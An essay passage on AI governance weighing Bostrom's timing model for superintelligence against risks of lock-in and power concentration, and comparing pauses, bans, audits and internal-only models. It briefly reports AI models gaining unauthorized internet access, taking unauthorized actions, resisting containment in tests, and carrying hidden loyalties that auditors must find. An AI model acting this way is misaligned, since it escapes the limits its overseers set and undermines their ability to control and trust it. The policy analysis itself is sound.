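Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible view and doesn't claim that it is correct. He thinks it is useful to study the parts separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they want to benefit everyone who might ever live. Another commenter supports this with a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. This finding is weak support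 for ignoring the future, since people can think extinction is very bad without thinking it is uniquely bad.

The economist Chad Jones looked at a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarizes it, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but could cause human extinction in any year. The best length of time depends greatly on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept much more risk in total.

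Jones's model is about extinction, but similar reasoning applies to lock-in. Higher incomes alone would be a poor reason for rich countries to risk dictatorship, because a family that already has a comfortable home gains little from a second one. Extra decades of healthy life would be a better reason, provided the dictator let people have them.

### Whose decision is it?

One of the harshest responses to Bostrom comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström, who says Bostrom's earlier work greatly influenced his own views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he objects that Bostrom's model counts people's wellbeing and largely ignores their preferences. He guesses that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent.

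Häggström is also shocked that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't think everyone has to, since requiring that would amount to a ban.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised a similar problem on LessWrong. He pointed out that a surgeon asks the patient before operating, whereas Bostrom's paper seems to let a planner decide. Bostrom answered that analyzing an operation's risks can help a patient choose, and that the analysis doesn't depend on who decides. He also expects that the process for deciding when to launch AI won't be the fairest possible, so he wants to know which way people should try to push it.

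That is a reasonable defense of the calculations, but consent matters more for lock-in than for most risks. If people agree to a launch that leads to permanent dictatorship, neither they nor their children can reverse the decision, whereas someone who survives a dangerous operation can refuse the next one.

Comparing expected values can also obscure who bears the loss. In the model, a 23 percent chance that a regime enslaves everyone is as bad as the certainty that it enslaves 23 percent of people and gives everyone else 1,400 years of life. Most people would refuse the second outcome. A reader raised the same objection using death instead of enslavement, and Bostrom replied that deliberately killing some people may be different from letting technology advance, and that an outcome in which some die and others live for centuries is also less equal. Lock-in could produce that inequality, but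 not at random, since the people who decide to launch are likely to be among those who end up in charge.

Häggström and Kulveit accuse the paper of a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would be best under certain assumptions. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also says without qualification that developing superintelligence is like surgery for a fatal condition, which readers could easily take as advice.

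In a global vote, the people with the least time left to live would be a small minority. Most of the world's population is young enough to expect to outlive a ten-year delay, so a majority could choose to wait even though many of the oldest voters would die before the launch. Those voters wouldn't have consented to the delay, but launching sooner would also expose people to a risk they might not consent to.

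## Would extra time produce better institutions?

A vote to wait would lower the risk of lock-in only if people used the time to make it harder for a small group to seize or keep control. Bostrom's formula assumes that the risk falls by the same percentage every year. That may be roughly true of safety research, where each experiment can make an AI a little safer. But a treaty protects nobody while it is still being negotiated, so waiting for institutions could bring no benefit for years and then a large one, or none if the talks fail.

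### What people would build

One safeguard is a rule about who may direct the strongest AI. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill warns that if superintelligent AI obeyed the board of the project that built it, and soon did 99 percent of the economy's work, that board could become something like a world government without anyone planning it. A rule adopted beforehand could require several independent bodies to approve any change to the AI's instructions.

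LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests requiring Congress to consent to major uses of AI by the US government, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. A president who wanted to automate the tax office would first have to explain whose orders the system would follow. This would partly replace the check that human staff now provide. It would protect people much less if the president's party controlled Congress and did whatever she asked.

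Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for any request to help with a coup. But nobody may know at the time whether an order is lawful. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office in April 2025, four months after he sent soldiers to parliament. Robot soldiers would have needed an instruction to follow that night, such as not to use force against a legislature until a court has ruled. Forethought wants companies to cover government work in this kind of detail in the documents that set out their models' values, and notes that companies are writing these documents now.

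A law-abiding AI is little use if someone has secretly made it loyal to one person, so outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties. They would need access to the model, its training data and the records of who changed what. MacAskill adds that security should limit what even senior executives can do to a model. If three independent audits each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, there would be a one in eight chance that all three missed it. But teams that used the same method might all miss it for the same reason.

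A hidden loyalty in one AI system is less dangerous when control is shared. An army that buys AI from several companies doesn't lose everything if one company's systems turn against it. MacAskill applies the same idea to countries. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make chips or equipment that AI developers can't easily replace, and new factories take years to build, so early in an intelligence explosion these countries would have the bargaining power to demand a share in decisions. He also favors building AGI through a multilateral project, even if only the United States and a few allies took part, provided that its members balanced one another. A joint project run by one strong director would make the problem worse.

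Rival countries will share control or slow down only if they can check that the others are doing the same. Inspectors could track AI chips and leading researchers, or count new power stations, which are hard to hide. MacAskill thinks the US and China could start with small pledges and make larger ones once each has seen the other keep its word. Inspectors would have to catch cheating much sooner if capability doubled every month than if it doubled every year, because a head start of the same length would give the cheater a much larger lead.

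MacAskill's last proposal is that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Expiry matters more with AI, which could enforce a rule forever. MacAskill suggests that the deadline could depend on the amount of computing done instead of the date, in case AI causes a century of change in a few years. He thinks expiry suits questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AIs should have.

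But whoever is in power when a rule expires decides what happens next. In 2001 the US Congress passed the Patriot Act with several surveillance powers due to lapse at the end of 2005, then kept extending them for more than a decade. Expiry dates are also dangerous on rules that restrain the powerful, because a company that had become dominant in the meantime would let a limit on its own power run out.

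### How long does it take?

Agreements have taken much longer to reach than to propose. The United States put forward a plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

| Institution | Starting point | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | First atomic bomb, 1945 | 1957 | 12 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | First atomic bomb, 1945 | 1970 | 25 |
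| Intelsat's permanent agreements | Interim agreements, 1964 | 1973 | 9 |
| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Start of talks, 1981 | 1988 | 7 |
| EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Proposal, 2021 | 2027, on the revised timetable | 6–7 |
| California's law on frontier AI | First bill, 2024 | 2026 | 2 |

Five countries already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic had a later agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in mind as a model when it suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. That treaty worked because inspectors could visit missile sites and watch the missiles being destroyed. An inspector who visits a data center can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new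 model or answering customers' questions. The missile treaty also ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew.

The EU AI Act shows that rules can lag behind AI even when no hostile powers are involved in the negotiations. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while the Act was still being negotiated, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, were not due to apply until August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices.

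California was faster. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025, which took effect the following January. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York now require developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' risks. These documents are useful for overseeing a company, but they don't determine whose orders its AI obeys.

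An institution can start sooner if it begins under temporary terms, as Intelsat did. Members of this international project, which built the first global satellite communications network, signed temporary agreements in 1964 and began negotiating permanent ones in 1969. Intelsat operated under the temporary agreements until the permanent ones came into force in 1973. MacAskill says that the temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the US to join.

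The table lists six efforts that produced something and leaves out the many that failed, so it makes institutions look quicker to build than they are. It still helps to show how much delay people should accept. Suppose a set of institutions would halve a 23 percent risk of lock-in, but only once complete. With the death rates in Bostrom's model, and a lock-in as bad as death, people alive today would do better to wait if completion took less than about six years. If lock-in were as bad as a successful launch is good, the limit would be nearly 15 years. For someone who counts all future lives equally, expects lock-in to destroy half their value and puts the background risk of extinction at 0.1 percent a year, the limit would be about 63 years.

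An institution that took as long to create as the atomic energy agency would therefore come too late for the first group but in time for the other two. A California-style law would come in time for all three groups, but few people would expect it to halve the risk.

Work on institutions can start long before any delay to general AI. If general AI is eight years away and the institutions need twelve years of work, a four-year delay is enough. Starting a year sooner shortens the necessary delay by a year, and doing so doesn't require anyone to die waiting for general AI.

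### Institutions can also get weaker

Waiting helps only if, by the end of the delay, the checks on leaders are stronger or the leaders are better people. Recent history is discouraging. V-Dem's report for 2025 found that the level of democracy experienced by the average person had fallen back to where it was in 1985, and its report a year later put it back at the 1978 level. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, reported in 2025 that global freedom had declined for the nineteenth year in a row. Conditions had worsened in 60 countries and improved in 34.

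If people in 2005 had delayed general AI by twenty years to let democracy grow stronger, it would have arrived in a less free world. The next twenty years may go differently, since freedom spread widely between the mid-1970s and the end of the century. These indices also measure conditions such as fair elections and a free press, whereas some safeguards against an AI-enabled coup are technical. A country could slip in the rankings while its engineers got much better at finding hidden loyalties in AI systems. But the engineers need access to those systems, and weak courts and legislatures can't force a company or a president to grant it.

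Extra time improves the odds of getting a better leader only if people can wait for a suitable one before going ahead with general AI. Suppose that half of all presidents would respect limits on their control of AI. With two terms to choose from, the chance of getting at least one such president rises from 50 to 75 percent. But the leader in office would have a lot of influence over when to go ahead, and a would-be dictator is unlikely to support waiting for her successor.

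### When is a year worth most?

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have an AGI they could put to use. He calls the time until then Phase 1, and any deliberate pause afterward Phase 2.

Phase 2 begins with what Bostrom calls a "safety windfall", because researchers can raise the real system's abilities slowly and use it to help with their own work. After a year or so, safety progress falls back to roughly its Phase 1 pace, and several years later it becomes very slow. So a month of pause early in Phase 2 could reduce the risk of an accident more than a year of delay now would. In some of his scenarios, it is even worth hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the windfall. In one, AGI would normally take five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

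Auditing would probably improve once general AI exists, because auditors can't search a system for hidden loyalties before then, and they could use AI to read records that would take people decades. Fear might also help governance. By August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline between their capitals and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. However, negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so the leaders had drafts to return to.

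Another reason for hope, MacAskill argues, is that those now in power might well agree to slow down, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten all of them, including the leaders of the US and China. They would have to act quickly, though.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last century's technological change squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy later wrote that if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Institutions such as parliaments also have fixed schedules, which wouldn't get shorter just because an AI could design a weapon in an afternoon. When the results of the main Pfizer COVID vaccine trial came in, the US drug regulator took almost a month to hold its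 advisory meeting, and its rules required 15 days' public notice.

Agreements to share power also become harder to reach once people know who is winning. MacAskill argues that a country should prefer a guaranteed 80 percent of an enormous gain to an 80 percent chance of all of it. But if its lead grows until it is 99 percent sure of winning, it has much less reason to accept 80 percent. The same is true of smaller agreements, such as his suggested clause in new space laws that would make any claim to resources outside the solar system depend on international agreement. Hardly anyone would object today, because few expect to make such a claim soon, but the first company able to send out probes would object strongly.

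Extra time is therefore most valuable to auditors after AGI exists, while negotiators need it before anyone has a clear lead. Bostrom's argument for hurrying through Phase 1 may be correct for accidents, but hurrying would leave less time for the agreements that can't wait until Phase 2.

Bostrom's treatment of testing is easier to apply here. In a later version of his model, researchers test the AI each time they cut the risk by another 20 percent. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30 percent of the time. Such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they expose very dangerous systems. The best plan is then to launch when the results are good enough, rather than on a date fixed in advance.

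A delay meant to improve institutions could also end when certain conditions were met: outside auditors have had full access to the model, the chief executive can no longer change its instructions alone, and the government obeyed the last court order against it. A leader could meet the last condition by behaving well until she had the AI, but the other two would be harder to fake.

### What did the slowdowns of 2026 buy?

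AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of how people use extra time. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools" to slow progress across the industry. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

OpenAI announced a two-week training pause and more security controls in August, after a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, Fortune's AI newsletter, 2026). It stopped training and testing its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after one of them gained limited internet access. Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions. About 150 of its product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had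 to meet security criteria before returning to its old job (Axios, 2026).

That autumn, Anthropic's chief executive called for a more general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must make wise use of the time we gain" (Amodei, 2026). In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

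A six-week delay may be long for one company in a close race, but it gives the world hardly any extra time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a postponement five times as long would barely cover the US drug regulator's 15 days' notice.

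Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to do AI research. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

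All these estimates come from one model of how AI progress will speed up, so an error in that model could make them all wrong. But the conclusion that one company can't gain much time by pausing one kind of work doesn't depend on the model's details.

The companies used their pauses mostly to secure and contain their own models. Better security helps keep thieves and spies from tampering with a model's loyalties, but it does little to stop a chief executive who already has access. None of the pauses produced a binding rule on who may direct the strongest AI or an international body that could verify a slowdown.

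They did produce proposals. Amodei wants the law to require outside testing and evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, and to let the government block dangerous models. The evaluators could be a check on a company's leaders if they looked for hidden loyalties as well as accidents. The power to block models would not restrain the government itself. At the end of November, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leaders had suggested agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, which does not show who controls the model.

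Critics doubt that the companies should be in charge of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026), called the summer's slowdowns a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Good laws also need preparation. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined an OpenAI blueprint for regulating frontier AI and found that its apparent list of duties is really a sequence, in which important steps depend on things the blueprint doesn't mention.

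Pauses of a few weeks don't show that a delay of several years would be wasted. The companies were trying to prevent accidents, and no legislature could have done much in that time. Anthropic's security criteria also show, on a small scale, how a pause can be set to end when the necessary work is done. A government could set similar criteria for oversight and make a company wait until auditors had the access they needed.

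A longer delay would require more than one country to take part. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the US stopped alone, it would lose that lead in about the time California took to pass its milder bill. Lifland thinks the US should pause AI research as soon as possible anyway, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The missile treaty took seven years from the start of talks, so negotiators would have to work several times faster or persuade both countries to hold back while they talked.

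## Could a delay itself cause lock-in?

To slow AI down together, the United States and China would need inspectors, penalties and someone to decide when the delay was over. Those powers could help a small group take control. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides postponing the benefits of AI. Many of them would waste the delay or make a later one harder to get. If a pause came too early, for example, people might decide that pausing was pointless. Badly written rules might keep companies busy with paperwork without reducing the real dangers.

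Other items on the list could lead to the kind of lock-in the delay was meant to prevent. Governments might build a strong system of control to enforce the pause and drift toward totalitarianism. They might exempt military work, which would leave the armed forces with the strongest AI. Research might move to countries that refused to cooperate. Politicians might keep extending a short pause until it became a permanent ban. That would be a lock-in even without a dictator, because it would settle one of the most important questions about the long-run future.

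Bostrom also warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving while a pause holds back AI itself, so that AI advances quickly when the pause ends. A lead of a few months matters most when progress is fast, so the first company or government to restart could gain a larger advantage than it would have had without the pause.

### Would a ban need a police state?

By September 2023, tens of thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training AI more powerful than GPT-4. In an online debate that month about pausing AI, the writer Matthew Barnett argued that a long ban with no end date would probably require a world government, and plausibly a worldwide police state.

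Barnett's main reason was that AI keeps getting cheaper to build. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. Researchers had also estimated that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result in image recognition about every nine months. If both trends continued through a ten-year ban, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $6,000 at the end. Inspectors could start by watching a few enormous data centers, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a few thousand dollars. They might also have to stop people from publishing ideas about algorithms. Barnett added that the damage could outlast the ban, just as decades of communist rule still affect how people vote in eastern Germany.

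But a ban would slow these trends, because it would remove much of the reason to buy AI chips or study how to train large models. If both trends ran at a quarter of their former speed, the same training run would still cost about $50 million after ten years. Few people could afford that, and they would need a building full of chips.

So monitoring chips need not mean mass surveillance. Nuclear inspectors measure uranium without reading anyone's letters, and AI inspectors could keep a register of large chip purchases without tracking what ordinary people say or do. But this works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of chips, so it suits a five-year delay much better than a fifty-year one.

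One of Barnett's critics replied that people and states would almost certainly rather end a pause than accept totalitarian rule. Barnett had claimed only that a ban would eventually fail without a police state, not that its supporters wanted one. He compared the problem to tax havens, which survive even though most governments would like to get rid of them.

A ban also denies would-be rulers their best tool. A regime that enforced the ban with human police would still depend on people who could refuse orders and leaders who would grow old. It could be very cruel, but it would probably fall eventually, as past dictatorships have. This argument is weaker if a single world authority enforces the ban. Caplan thought political unification would make lasting totalitarianism much more likely, even without general AI. The argument fails if the enforcers are allowed to use the AI they forbid to everyone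 else.

### Who keeps the AI during a ban?

Quintin Pope, another writer in the 2023 debate, argued that AI favors centralized power by default. Developers can copy an AI, reset it, control everything it sees and test it in millions of situations, and it has no legal right to object, so they have more control over it than anyone has over human employees. The best AI is also very expensive to build. Pope expected governments, companies and rich people to be able to turn money directly into very loyal intelligence.

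Pope thought that regulation could spread power or concentrate it. A pause that stopped all the leading companies would probably spread power more widely, because others could catch up, but one that stopped only half of them would probably let the other half pull further ahead. He also worried about giving a government panel broad discretion over who could use AI and for what. Politicians would fight for control of the panel, and its officials would have a reason never to admit that anyone had solved the alignment problem. He wanted regulators to base their decisions on narrow, measurable safety criteria.

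A ban with a military exemption is an extreme case of stopping only some developers. Suppose a country froze civilian AI while the capability of its military AI kept doubling every year. After five years, the army's AI would be 32 times as capable as anything available to judges, journalists or the opposition. The gap could be even larger, because engineers whose civilian projects had become illegal might join the military one. Bostrom expects such an exemption to reduce democratic oversight and increase the risk of an AI-assisted coup. A ban only in democracies would similarly make an autocracy more likely to take the lead.

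Pope expected even simple training methods to keep very capable AI under control. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the companies' strongest unreleased models have been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. AI that its owners can't control is a poor tool for a dictator, so this may protect people from a coup for a while, but the protection would disappear if developers solved the problem.

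His warning about regulation has held up better. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how White House export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, applied to all foreign nationals and were so complicated to follow that Anthropic pulled both products. Stimson Center warns that governments can use such restrictions as political leverage over AI companies. Other countries also learned that the United States could cut off their access at will.

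### When a temporary ban doesn't end

Temporary bans on technology sometimes become permanent, but not always. Biologists adopted a moratorium on some kinds of genetic engineering in 1974 and soon lifted it. In 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, then resumed three years later. But when Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors for three months in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, most of them never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. Barnett also cites the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, which led to a treaty in 1963. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, so that halt is also an example of a pause that ended too soon.

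Barnett expected a pause on AI to continue by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. If the law required proof, the pause might last for decades.

Bostrom suggests that people might also keep putting off the launch, just as a swimmer at the edge of a cold lake may sincerely intend to jump in but keep deciding to wait one more minute. This could happen even without procrastination. If healthy, middle-aged people always made the decision, each generation of leaders might prefer to wait a few decades, then hand over to another generation with the same preference. Competition would normally prevent this, so Bostrom is more concerned about a single dominant country or an international body that could choose the date freely.

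In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. No major government has imposed such restrictions since, and the company pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, but three years is too short to show that he was wrong.

Even a small chance that a pause never ends can outweigh its benefits for people alive today. In the earlier example based on Bostrom's timing model, the chance of lock-in starts at 23 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If lock-in is as bad as death, the best wait is two years, but it adds less than eight years to an average life expectancy of more than a thousand. A 1 percent chance that the pause never ends would cancel this gain. If lock-in is as bad as a successful launch is good, the best wait is 8.6 years, and it is still worthwhile unless the chance that it never ends is above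 about 19 percent.

People who count all future lives equally should care much more about whether a ban is permanent. A 200-year ban would deprive everyone alive today of the benefits, but the loss would be tiny compared with a billion-year future, most of which a permanent ban might forfeit.

### Would winning the race be safer?

Some people oppose any delay because they want a democracy to reach superintelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this plan undermines itself. Its supporters assume superintelligence would give a country overwhelming military power. But AI that could defeat a nuclear-armed rival would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home, and courts and elections probably couldn't restrain them. A race would make this worse, because the government would have to work quickly and in secret, without asking the public.

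The winner would first have to avoid two other disasters. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would make China's nuclear weapons useless, they might attack the data centers before the project was finished. The developers might also lose control of the AI, especially if they had rushed.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather see both hold back than win the race, and races only because it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, with invented scores, that joint restraint is worth 4 to a country, racing alone 3, racing against a rival 2, and holding back while the rival races 1. The country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If being left behind scores −10 instead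 of 1, it needs to be more than 92 percent sure. Inspections can provide that confidence.

They think inspectors could do this because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. The companies closest to superintelligence make money by selling general-purpose AI, so a secret project and a new product could look much the same from outside.

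Their argument assumes, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. People who reject that assumption can reject the conclusion, but they should then worry less about an autocracy building it first. The argument also supports only a joint delay. If the United States stopped and China didn't, Chinese leaders would face the same temptation with less restraint from courts and elections.

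### The NSA and code-breaking AI

In late 2026, the US government held back one kind of AI research without passing a law. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused this research at the NSA's request. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, says that Google paused too, and that the NSA is considering requiring researchers to get security clearances and companies to show it any significant findings first.

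There are good reasons for secrecy, since criminals who could break common encryption might empty bank accounts or shut down hospitals. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had restricted access to their findings and would not publish their methods. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work.

But a government could also use the findings to read its opponents' messages. If the NSA saw all the weaknesses first, then for a time few others could exploit them or defend against them. The agency answers to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom President Trump has also chosen to lead a task force on superintelligence. One official would therefore have great influence over both the intelligence agencies and AI policy.

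So far, the NSA doesn't seem to be hoarding the discoveries. In early December it publicly urged everyone to switch to stronger encryption, which will make the weaknesses less useful to its own spies too. The restriction is also narrow, so it should do little to delay new medicines.

The way the government imposed the restriction is more worrying, because judges and legislators can't check a regime they don't know about. The talks remained secret for months. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government's approach to encryption is smart.

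The pause also may not keep the knowledge in safe hands. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Geo News, expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans can't. One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese companies are working on the same problems, the pause has used up most of the American lead in this field. Some foreign cryptographers working for American companies could lose access to their own results.

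### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies may also decide to keep their strongest models to themselves. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely. Some people want to reserve future models for internal use, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

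AI companies already keep some models for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used a model that the company didn't plan to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions for research.

Keeping a model private delays the public's access but not necessarily the company's progress. If the company uses the model to build a better one, the gap between insiders and everyone else can grow. Suppose capability doubles every three months. The company's private AI would be about 1.6 times as capable as the best public AI with a two-month lead, and 16 times as capable with a one-year lead. With the longer lead, an executive who wanted to seize power would have much better AI than the auditors, police and journalists who might stop her.

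*Beware delaying public deployment* makes a related case for releasing models promptly. It argues that broad access spreads power among more people, gives society a better chance to understand what AI can do, and lets outsiders use the AI for things like safety research and helping people cooperate.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a company whose AI can do research may prefer to use it privately rather than sell competitors the same advantage. So outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is holding a model back out of caution or self-interest. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

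Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes changing Amodei's idea of a legal waiting period. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. If a model was too dangerous to release, the company couldn't use it to build the next one either, so it would have to slow down along with everyone else.

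The drawback is that a company in a hurry would have a strong reason to release a dangerous model. If the model could break encryption or design a virus, wide access might be worse than a few months of secrecy. Lawmakers could instead let independent auditors and rival developers test such a model, and forbid the company to build on it until the tests were finished. Selling limited products based on the model, such as a tool for medical research, would bring some of the benefits sooner but wouldn't narrow the gap in power.

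### Which delays are least likely to concentrate power?

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead by taking extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority, shrinks the leader's advantage, and ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. But current leads last only a few months, and the company's executives would have sole use of the system during the pause.

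He thinks a government moratorium could last longer but would carry more risk of militarization and of a coup by the government. It would be more likely to become permanent if it grew out of a popular movement against AI than if experts introduced it as a practical measure. A government could instead allow AI that met certain safety standards, but he doubts officials could define the standards precisely enough.

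An international ban might prevent secret military work if it covered every country's armed forces and had effective inspections. But it would be the hardest kind of delay to end, since AI development couldn't continue anywhere else, and the body enforcing it might become a step toward world dictatorship.

The table compares these designs with the others discussed above.

| Design | Who has the strongest AI meanwhile? | What ends it? | Main danger |
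|---|---|---|---|
| One company uses up its lead | That company | A rival catches up | Its executives misuse the AI |
| National ban, military exempt | The armed forces | A government decision | The head of government seizes power |
| National ban, no exemptions | Possibly a rival country | A government decision | An autocracy takes the lead |
| Short US–China halt with inspections | Neither gains, if both comply | An agreed date | One side cheats |
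| Worldwide ban with no end date | Nobody, unless the enforcers are exempt | A decision by the international body | World dictatorship or a permanent ban |
| Strongest models stay inside companies | Those companies | The companies' own decision | Insiders build up a growing lead |

Exemptions from a delay probably matter most, because they determine who still has the AI. The enforcers shouldn't be exempt, because an agency that searched for illegal AI projects while running a stronger one of its own would have the means and the legal authority to stop any rival. Governments may refuse to give up military AI altogether, but they could agree to let inspectors into military data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile sites.

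The scope of a ban affects how much power its enforcers need. They have to watch chips and electricity to stop the largest training runs, but to stop all progress in algorithms they would have to watch what scientists write. That surveillance would be far more dangerous in the hands of a government that wanted to silence its critics.

An expiry date helps only if the ban has a real chance of lapsing. Suppose a ban expires every two years unless a legislature renews it. If each renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing, the ban will last ten years on average, with an 11 percent chance of lasting more than 20. If each renewal has a 95 percent chance, the average is 40 years. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would make a permanent ban less likely, but also make it easier for AI companies to block a renewal that was still needed.

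The short joint halt seems the least likely of these designs to concentrate power. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were about equally advanced in AI, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centers were idle. But better institutions usually take years to build, so the two governments would probably have to extend the halt several times. Each extension would give them another chance to demand an exemption for their own armed forces.
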